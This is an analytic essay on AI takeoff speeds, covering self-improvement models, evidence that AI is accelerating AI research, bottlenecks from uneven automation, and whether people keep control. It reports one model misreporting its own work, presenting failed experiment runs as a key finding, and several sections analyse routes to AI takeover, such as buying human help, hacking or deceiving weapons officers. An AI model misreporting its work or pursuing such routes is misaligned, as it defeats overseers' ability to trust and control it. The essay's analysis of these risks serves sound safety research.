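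The timing of a ban makes this problem worse. Small accidents are common but change few minds, and Cappelen and colleagues expect large ones to be rarer and more persuasive. The accidents most likely to persuade governments are also ones that only very capable AI could cause. If governments wait for such an accident before imposing a ban, AI may already be close to the danger threshold or past it. They would then also have to restrict the use of existing systems, for example by requiring that judges, soldiers and senior officials be human. These rules would be harder to enforce than a limit on a few dozen data centres, because they would apply to every employer who could save money by breaking them.

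## Moderate takeoffs

A moderate takeoff runs to completion within months or years, unlike plateaus and stalls, which prevent or postpone takeoff. Much of the fear of fast takeoff is that people would have no time to react, and much of the fear of slow takeoff is that change would be too gradual to provoke a reaction. Neither fear fits a two-year takeoff very well. People might be better able to respond than in either extreme, or they might face the dangers of both.

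### A model of self-improvement

Suppose AI systems do all the research that improves AI, using a fixed stock of chips. Let A be the level of AI software, which one can picture as the number of AI researchers those chips can run, and let R be all the research done so far. A simple model from economics connects them:

A = R^r

dR/dt = A

The exponent r is the *returns to research*, the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. The second equation means that better software speeds up research.

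After each doubling of A, AI does research twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one did. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the one before, and AI that works twice as fast can't keep up. If r is 1.3, each doubling needs only 1.7 times as much, so the doublings get shorter. Here are the results if the first doubling takes six months:

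| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8, 11, 15 | 27 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 6, 5.1, 4.4, 3.7 | 2.7 years |

At r = 1.3, all the later doublings, however many there are, fit inside roughly 41 months unless something intervenes.

How long takeoff lasts depends on more than whether r is above or below 1, which people often treat as the line between an explosion and a fizzle. It also depends on how many doublings separate human-level AI from AI far beyond it, which nobody knows. If three are enough, takeoff takes 25 months even at r = 0.7. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If millions of AI researchers started work at once and the first doubling took a week, ten doublings at r = 0.7 would take about a year, even though each would take longer than the last.

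The stock of chips could also grow. If the chips available for research doubled every year, software at r = 0.7 would keep doubling about every five months instead of slowing down, and a thousandfold gain would take a little over four years instead of 27. So a moderate takeoff is possible even if self-improvement can't sustain itself, as long as the stock of research chips keeps growing.

### Experiments and training runs

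The model assumes that research needs only researchers, but they also need computing power to test their ideas. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace extra computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that it can in the paper's baseline model, but not in an alternative model built around frontier experiments. Clever researchers can do a great deal with few chips if small experiments show which ideas work, but not if testing an idea takes something close to a full-size training run.

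The model also treats many weak researchers as equal to a few brilliant ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits r into *efficiency returns*, which measure how quickly a fixed stock of chips can do more of the research that AI can already do, and *capability returns*, which measure how quickly AI takes over tasks that only people could do before. The tasks left to people limit progress if only efficiency improves, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. Progress accelerates without more people or chips only if both returns are above 1.

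Tadepalli estimates capability returns at 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and efficiency returns at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). In simulations that draw values from these ranges, self-sustaining acceleration occurs 49% of the time. That share rises from 0% in the 20% of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the 20% with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because the model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

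Training takes time as well as chips. In the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, Toby Ord calls the time to go once round the loop the *generation time*. He compares the loop to the feedback between a microphone and a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the howl gets louder about every tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap. AI also improves in steps, but each can take months.

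Ord proves that a true *singularity*, in which capability approaches infinity by a fixed date, is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes a month, there is no singularity even if each AI system is a million times better than the last, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any date. If each cycle takes half as long as the one before, adding the same small amount of capability every time is enough to produce one. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring the generation time arbitrarily close to zero.

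This rules out the infinity at month 41, so Ord's result is a strong objection to a literal singularity. It is only a weak objection to a moderate takeoff, because it doesn't make the takeoff slow. If r is 1.3 and AI researchers get better only when developers release a new generation, which happens every three months, the thousandfold gain arrives after about 42 months instead of 32.

Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis has a similar limit. He argues that its defenders assume implausible growth, partly because good ideas get harder to find. The economic record supports him on that point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing at a steady rate. But ideas also get harder to find at r = 1.3, where each doubling takes 70% more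 research than the last. The outcome depends on whether the difficulty grows faster than the researchers improve. The older industries offer little guidance on that, because products like tractors don't do the research that improves them.

### How strong is the loop?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated r by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of researchers had grown. They concluded that software had probably improved faster, which puts r above 1. If so, the first systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months without new chips. Eth and Davidson accept that experiments and training runs would slow this process, but they think the same software improvements would make both cheaper and quicker.

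The weak point in their estimate is that computing power grew quickly throughout the period they studied. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from having more chips to experiment on, in which case r is lower than they estimate.

Cunningham and colleagues used more recent data and a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score. They calculated that AI progress would accelerate without extra people or chips if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, based on what engineers report about working with AI. By this estimate, the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, but it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will reach the threshold soon. They also warn that reaching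 it might accelerate progress only temporarily, because a shortage of data or computing power could weaken the loop again.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed look inside a company came in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

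The main public evidence that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is the company's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

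METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. So the public has good evidence that Anthropic has sped up and weaker evidence of how much, but has little more than METR's judgement to support the claim that AI is the main cause.

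Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers the report the most important news about AI risk in years. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument is that doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers:

1. Capability depends on training compute as well as better methods. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast.
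2. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. If the two matter equally, research labour has to increase by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, the necessary increase is perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive, which fits with AI speeding up progress, although people can easily misjudge their own speed. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, and a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. Her third step also gives the best reason to doubt this. If AI has to provide more and more help just to sustain the new pace, a doubling of the pace in 2026 doesn't imply another in 2027.

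### The sceptics' numbers

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued six weeks before METR reported that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam's chart of the loop draws on the model of Cunningham and colleagues, whose rough figures imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times as strong (15% instead of 9%). The available data don't settle the matter, since two careful readings of the same model differ this much.

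The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the rest of Naam's case: OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process, each gain in capability should add less speed than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign in September that progress had accelerated. METR's report weakens that last point, since it covers models Naam could not examine. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace.

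Smith also cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They conclude from their model of self-improvement that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

The cost of advancing AI, which Garicano and Imas measured, can rise even as the cost of repeating what AI can already do falls. Epoch AI measured the latter and found that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year, a finding Tabarrok (2026) discusses in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. For example, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science at a cost of about 30 cents a question, and by mid-2026 a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Falling prices strengthen the loop because the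 same budget pays for more AI researchers. Tadepalli's result depends mostly on this kind of efficiency progress.

For the opposing view, Smith quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks AI research resembles mathematics. In both fields a computer can check many of the answers, so AI can practise thousands of times. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The comparison gives good reason to expect AI to become excellent at thinking of improvements to AI. It is less useful for predicting how fast progress would follow, because testing those improvements can require buying more chips, unlike checking a proof.

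### Where the two sides agree

METR asked how much faster Anthropic is moving than it used to, while Naam asked whether AI could sustain progress by itself if money and chips stopped growing. Their answers could both be right, because AI can double the speed of research even if each further gain takes more resources than the last. Garicano and Imas describe much the same situation from the accounts.

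Eth and Davidson asked about a later stage, when AI does all the research. Today people still do much of the work and slow down the rest, so their answer could be right even if the loop is too weak now.

Cotra takes seriously the possibility that the speed-up will compound within a year, while Naam expects extremely rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology but no sudden explosion. Another year of data may not settle this disagreement, because at r = 1.3 each doubling is only about 15% shorter than the last, and METR's uncertainty about the present speed-up is much larger than that. But their common ground matters more for the two-case argument. If Naam is right and companies keep buying chips, AI could still go from human level to far beyond it within years. Many sceptics of an intelligence explosion are therefore describing something close to a moderate takeoff.

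### Is it too slow to surprise anyone?

Takeoff speed has little effect on one of the four conditions for sudden takeover, whether AI systems would want power, but a large effect on another, whether people respond in time. A takeoff lasting a weekend would provide no warning shots of the kind Carlsmith describes. In an eighteen-month takeoff with a new generation of AI every three months, developers would see about six generations, and each could provide one.

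But people have to notice the change. Mowshowitz was struck by how many specialists the METR report surprised, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Companies keep their best models to themselves for a time, so a change that took a year can surprise outsiders. Checks can also lag behind. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A delay of nearly four months is tolerable when software doubles every six months, but in the r = 1.3 example it would be longer than the fourth doubling takes.

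Two takeoffs of the same length could give people very different chances to respond, depending on whether progress speeds up or slows down. At r = 1.3, software improves a thousandfold in 32 months, but only about 32-fold in the first 22. It improves another 32-fold in the last ten months, so most of the time to react passes before the most alarming systems exist. At r = 0.7, the quickest doublings come first, and people have more and more time to study each later one.

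Acceleration also makes it harder for a rival to act as a check. Suppose one developer is always six months behind another. The leader's software is twice as good as the follower's if quality doubles every six months, but about three times as good if it doubles every 3.7 months, even though the lag is the same. Ord adds that when each new model is a bigger jump than the last, society has less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful ones.

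### Is it too fast for institutions?

Bostrom expected that a moderate takeoff would give people time to use existing institutions but not to build new ones. Recent history mostly supports this. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and it entered into force in August 2024, so passing one law took about as long as the whole r = 1.3 series. By contrast, governments closed borders and schools within weeks when COVID-19 spread, because the danger was obvious and they already had the powers. In eighteen months, a government could do a great deal if it already had inspectors in AI companies and the legal power to halt a training run, but very little if it had to start by drafting a bill.

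Gradual loss of control would probably take longer than a moderate takeoff, because organisations rarely change that quickly. A two-year takeoff might well end while most workers still had jobs and most states still needed their taxes. So premise 3 doesn't describe the takeoff itself very well, though gradual loss of control could come afterwards, as it could after a takeoff lasting a weekend.

Hasty decisions can also produce in a few years what drift would produce over decades. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years, and that people would then face one hard-to-reverse decision after another, such as how to deal with new weapons of mass destruction or autocracies that run on AI. A government that rushes to hand its defences to AI because a rival is about to do the same may be unable to take them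 back. People would make such decisions openly rather than drift into them, but with too little time to think them through.

The most hopeful feature of a moderate takeoff is that it would be hard to ignore. Workers may not notice people gradually losing influence over forty years, but they will notice if their profession disappears between one election and the next. The revolt Jedlička expects is much more plausible at this speed than in a slow decline. The events of 2026 only partly support this idea, since they led to pauses at OpenAI and a voluntary accord but no binding limit on capability.

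The possibility of a moderate takeoff doesn't by itself refute the two-case argument. Premise 1 still holds if a single line divides fast from slow. But a moderate takeoff weakens the support for premises 2 and 3, because people would have the time and motive to act. They would still have to succeed, and their controls would have to keep working after the takeoff ended.

### Would a slower route to the same place matter?

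Smith doubts that explosions are the right thing to argue about. In his introduction to Naam's essay, he wrote that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

This supports Krakovna's point that the danger doesn't depend on an explosion. If Smith's forecast is right, strongly superhuman AI will exist within about thirteen years, and people will still need a way to keep control of it.

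The route still matters, because safety research and passing laws take time. By 2040, American voters will have chosen a president at least three times, and safety researchers will have studied dozens of generations of models. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, superintelligence may arrive before the next presidential election, after only a handful of model generations.

Smith's forecast also depends more on the strength of the loop than it seems to. If r is above 1, software progress could keep accelerating on the chips companies already own, so a ban on new ones would do little to stop it. If Naam is right, AI reaches 2040's level only if investors and governments keep paying for increasing amounts of computing power. A financial crash, a war over Taiwan or a treaty could then slow it greatly. In the example with r = 0.7, freezing the supply of chips increases the time needed for a thousandfold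 gain from about four years to 27.

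## Uneven automation, domain by domain

AI's abilities are improving at different rates, though forecasts of self-improvement often treat them as rising together. As of late 2026, AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, but it can't yet plan a small research project well enough to satisfy an employer.

If this unevenness lasts, takeoff may have no single speed. Bostrom measures takeoff from the point when a machine reaches roughly human-level general intelligence. Suppose AI passes people at mathematics in 2026, at office work in 2032 and at nursing in 2050. An observer who started measuring with mathematics would record a slow takeoff, while one who waited until AI matched people at everything would start in 2050, when most of its abilities were already far beyond human level, and would probably record a fast one. Premise 1 is hard to apply to such a history, and it is more useful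 to ask which abilities arrive early and which late.

### Why mathematics came early

An OpenAI system has solved the Yang–Mills problem, which is to determine whether the theories physicists use for the forces inside the atomic nucleus have a rigorous mathematical basis. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists OpenAI had appointed affirmed the version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems.

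AI systems can practice mathematics easily because a computer can mark each attempt and a wrong answer does no harm. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, and Linford thinks checking is becoming the work in short supply.

Other fields lack these advantages. Drugs have to be tested in living bodies, and AI can't shorten a trial that needs to follow patients for five years. Good nurses and builders rely on *tacit knowledge*, skills that people have but can't fully write down, so AI has little text to learn them from. Patients and courts may also want a person they can hold responsible, even where a machine would do the job equally well.

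Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated the first of these obstacles. The simulation assumed that each test of an idea took 100 times as long in the physical domain as in the digital one. Even a researcher who always picked the best available idea needed about 95 times as long to finish in the physical domain. This result follows closely from the assumption, but it shows that a cleverer researcher can run fewer useless tests without making the useful ones any faster.

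### Epoch AI's test on its own work

AI is also uneven at work that needs only a computer. Lee finds in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at programming.

The contrast is sharper in open-ended office work. In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

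Epoch AI marked the results against the standards it applies to employees, so a score of 100% would mean that it could safely hand the task over to AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure because a person has to find and fix whatever is wrong. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

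Epoch AI tested six newer models in November, and none met the employee standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so they can't yet check their own work the way Lean checks a proof.

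The test comes from one employer and has few tasks. Its rule is also strict, since a new employee would usually get comments on a first draft. It is still better evidence about jobs than a mathematics score. But it doesn't show that open-ended work is out of AI's reach, and if the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in under a month.

AI systems also score low on freelance work but are improving quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests them on whole projects in fields such as architecture, animation and audio, and people compare the results with a paid professional's (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in October 2025. By July 2026, the figure was 15.8%.

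In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He notes that this definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most jobs, where using a computer is one task among many.

### How one slow step limits the whole

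Most projects mix steps that AI can speed up with steps that it can't. If the steps have to happen one after another, and AI does a share s of the work k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the other 10 don't change, so the project takes 10.9 days, a speed-up of about 9.2. Infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only to 10. Having AI do 99 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast would help far more, making the project about 50 times as fast.

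The economist Benjamin Jones adds the possibility that a laboratory moves its money to wherever progress is slowest. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, some for people and some for machines. Progress depends on a kind of average of what the laboratory gets done on each:

rate of progress ∝ [average of (output on each task)^θ]^(1/θ)

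The number θ sets how much weak tasks hold back strong ones. Setting θ = 1 gives an ordinary average, so doing very well at one task can make up for failing at another. Setting θ = −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low values dominate. If two tasks both start at 1 and one improves without limit, the ordinary average also grows without limit, but the harmonic mean never passes 2. Jones cites estimates of θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. All are below zero, and the median is about −1.

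If θ is −1 and machines account for a third of research spending, making those machines infinitely productive would make research only 2.25 times as fast. The machine tasks would take no time, which would make the whole process 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could then spend the money it saved on the human tasks, which would speed them up by a further factor of 1.5.

AI could also take over tasks that people do now. If people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and AI is infinitely good at everything else, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 ÷ (2ρ ÷ 3)².

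| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones calls AI "transformative" if it speeds up progress tenfold. In this example, AI can't reach that mark, however clever it is, until it takes over slightly more than half of human researchers' work. That might happen quickly in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much later in drug development or particle physics. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize, but Jones doubts it has sped up drug design overall by much. He also expects a *double bottleneck*, because overall growth depends heavily on the industries that improve most slowly. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds that the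 spread of ideas between firms may limit growth more than the supply of ideas does.

The estimates of θ come from differences between people on research teams, and AI may not fit the same pattern. Even if the limits in the table hold, a fourfold speed-up would fit forty years of progress into ten, which is fast enough to strain most institutions.

### Intelligence saturation

Jones's limits come from the tasks that AI can't do. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that AI's effect on the economy would level off even if AI did all the thinking. They divide the economy into intelligence tasks, which someone could do remotely, and physical tasks, which need a body in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, although both take a lot of thought. Intelligence tasks are probably a large share of all tasks,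 since 60% of workers could work remotely at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic.

In their baseline model, intelligence tasks and physical tasks are *complements*, meaning that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. A meal needs a cook and a recipe, and beyond some point a better recipe barely improves the meal. So if physical production stays fixed, each addition to intelligence raises output by less than the one before, which they call *intelligence saturation*. As AI takes over intelligence tasks, people move into physical work. In the baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall because more and more people compete for that work. In another simulation, where AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise while intelligence tasks are being automated and then level off.

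The argument is strong for a world with few robots. Its weak point is the assumption that physical production grows slowly, since very capable AI could design robots and run the factories that make them. Some physical services also have virtual substitutes, such as video calls for doctor's visits. Kording and Marinescu accept that AI could raise output without limit if such substitution were easy enough. Saturation also limits economic output without limiting AI's control over the economy. AI could make nearly all the important decisions in an economy growing at 3% a year.

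### The "Goodhart singularity"

Jones asks what would follow if AI gained certain abilities. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automating AI research would quickly produce those it still lacks. The title comes from Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects automated researchers confined to a data centre to produce models with ever better test scores but no matching rise in general ability.

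Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programmers left records of their work on the internet, but for most jobs the internet holds only descriptions and advice. Learning more from each example wouldn't help with those jobs, because there are no examples to learn from. Simulations wouldn't help either, because AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand. Some of the information it needs doesn't exist until customers, voters or rivals react to what someone does. Reed concludes that AI will have to learn most skills by working in the real economy, which he thinks would delay superintelligence but not prevent it.

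Several results support him. Reed notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known programming test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. AI research poses the same difficulty. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time.

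The evidence against Reed is that AI has improved at tasks with no automatic grader, such as the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that a player has to work out without instructions. Reed could answer that games provide a clear score, and that AI companies may have bought practice material for the freelance trades. His argument gives good reason to doubt that superintelligence would emerge from a sealed data centre within months, but much less reason to expect any particular skill to stay out of AI's reach for decades.

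### Do the slow steps stay slow?

The main reply to these arguments is that bottlenecks change as AI improves. In Jones's table, the limit rises from 4 to 225 as AI takes over more human tasks, so it matters how long each task still needs a person. Epoch AI dropped one basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

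Laboratory work has also begun to change. Linford (2026), in *AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy*, reports that a Claude agent chose a gene therapy from 19 candidates and injected it into the brain of an epileptic mouse. The agent stopped itself when the equipment developed a fault. One operation is little evidence of how soon AI could run a whole laboratory, but it weakens the assumption that only humans can do bench work.

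Some delays would remain even with perfect robots. Measuring a drug's effect after ten years takes ten years, although AI might run more trials at once or find an earlier sign of the result. These delays protect people only if a catastrophe can't happen until they are over. They may slow a cure for dementia, which could need long trials, but they wouldn't slow an attack on a computer network.

### Missing abilities and sudden takeover

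A plan that needs several abilities can't succeed until AI has all of them. If a takeover required hacking, persuasion, new weapons and robots able to run factories, and the robots came twenty years after the rest, AI would spend those years superhuman at much else but unable to take over. People would have time to see it misbehave and to respond. Uneven automation can therefore long delay the point at which AI meets the ability condition for sudden takeover.

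However, Carlsmith's account requires AI to excel at only some of the tasks that bring power, and people might do the others. A system could pay technicians or persuade them to help. A missing ability protects people only if AI can't buy it, steal it or talk someone into providing it. An inability to do physical labour is unlikely to protect people, because many will do that work for whoever pays.

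If only people could repair power stations and make chips, AI systems that wiped people out would soon stop working. This dependence on people makes extinction less likely, but AI could still rule people by force and keep them working, as human conquerors often have.

### A fast jump in a slow world

AI can improve quickly at hacking, as it can at mathematics, because an attack either works or it doesn't, and AI can practise on copies of real software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit software flaws. In a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, a freely downloadable model called GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Mantell and Stewart report an estimate by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry that the best freely downloadable model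 trails the leading companies' models at hacking by only six or seven months, so a company that withholds a dangerous model doesn't delay public access to similar hacking abilities for long.

The same AI can help defenders find and repair flaws. But GLM 5.3 worked out its attacks by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. Writing repairs and attacks can both become very fast, while getting a repair onto millions of computers remains slow, and only defenders have to wait for that. Where this is the case, faster AI gives attackers a growing advantage.

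One dangerous field could therefore go through something like a fast takeoff while hospitals, schools and economic growth stayed ordinary. Hacking alone might not let AI seize and keep power, but it could start the kind of collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, or give AI control of weapons that armies had already automated. So far the warning signs are clearer in tests than in daily life. Cyber incidents have stayed flat since the first Fable model launched in June, according to Epoch AI data that Stewart (2026) highlights in *The Epoch Brief*.

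### One sector at a time

Uneven automation gives less protection against gradual loss of control, which would probably happen unevenly itself. AI might replace programmers first, then illustrators, then accountants. Each group would be too small to stop the change alone, and everyone else would benefit from cheaper software, illustrations and tax preparation. The broad revolt that Jedlička expects is easier to imagine if AI threatens most workers within the same few years.

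The bottleneck formula may also help explain why people might misjudge how much influence they have left. In the 100-day project, AI does 90% of the original work, but the human steps now take up more than 90% of the shortened schedule. Employers compete for people who can do those steps, so judging by wages and job advertisements, people may seem to matter as much as ever. That can change quickly once AI learns the last steps.

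Reed reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. If AI can learn most jobs only by doing them, companies that want better AI have to put it into firms, clinics and government offices. He thinks they may take over whole industries one after another. Reed welcomes this slower route because superintelligence couldn't arrive in secret, but it involves the growing dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

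### What would have to stay human

People can rule out a sudden takeover only if they keep something that AI needs in order to take over and can't get by buying it, stealing it or persuading them to hand it over. Control of weapons is the most plausible example. Soldiers and launch officers would have to give and confirm orders in person, and the weapons would have to stay off networks that AI could enter. Even these precautions might fail if AI systems could deceive the officers or acquire their own weapons.

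Whether people gradually lose control depends on how many of them institutions still need. A few thousand indispensable surgeons would give everyone else no leverage, so preventing that loss requires human work that employs a large part of the population. Care, construction, farming, repair and teaching together might be enough, and taxes on those wages would keep the state dependent on ordinary workers. Police, soldiers, judges and officials would also have to be human, so that they could refuse an order. Keeping culture human matters less, because a government that needs its citizens' work and taxes has reason to listen to them even if AI writes all the films.

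How long these domains stay human depends on what keeps AI out. If robots are too clumsy for the work, the protection lasts until they improve, and Kording and Marinescu assume only that this will happen slowly. A law that reserves certain posts for people has to survive competition from countries without one. Some customers may prefer a human teacher or carer however good the machines become. That preference could outlast any technical weakness, but only among people who can afford to pay for a human, and most people's money still comes from their work.

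## AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over a great deal of work while people continue to direct it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) uses "normal" for technologies such as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people used. If AI follows the same course, a slow takeoff can end well and premise 3 is false.

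"AI as Normal Technology" offers a description, a prediction and a prescription. It describes present AI as a tool and rejects comparisons with a separate species. It predicts that AI's largest effects will take decades and that people and organisations will keep most of the control. The paper calls this the median outcome and gives no probabilities.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments build resilience, the ability to absorb shocks and recover from them. In a January 2026 talk for the Internet Archive, Kapoor argued that controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation would concentrate power over AI, and he sees that concentration as one of the main dangers. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online law journal, reads the essay as implying that laws against the catastrophic harms of human-level AI would, for now, address the wrong problems.

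### Why AI might spread slowly

A more capable model changes little by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, lists what slows each stage:

| Stage | Example in software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Researchers crowd around the same popular ideas |
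| Products | Coding agents | Models are less reliable than they are capable, and the last errors are the hardest to remove |
| Early adoption | Individual programmers use the agents | People take time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Firms make software for each person or team | Organisations, laws and social norms change slowly |

Reliability matters most where errors have serious consequences. Kapoor notes that industries such as aviation may require a system to work 99.999% of the time. Getting there from 90% means cutting failures from one in ten to one in 100,000. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that a firm can't judge an agent by its average success rate alone. An agent that succeeds at 70% of its tasks might handle the same 70% every time, so the firm can safely give it those. But if it fails unpredictably at 30% of everything,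 somebody has to check all its work. Narayanan's team measured models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

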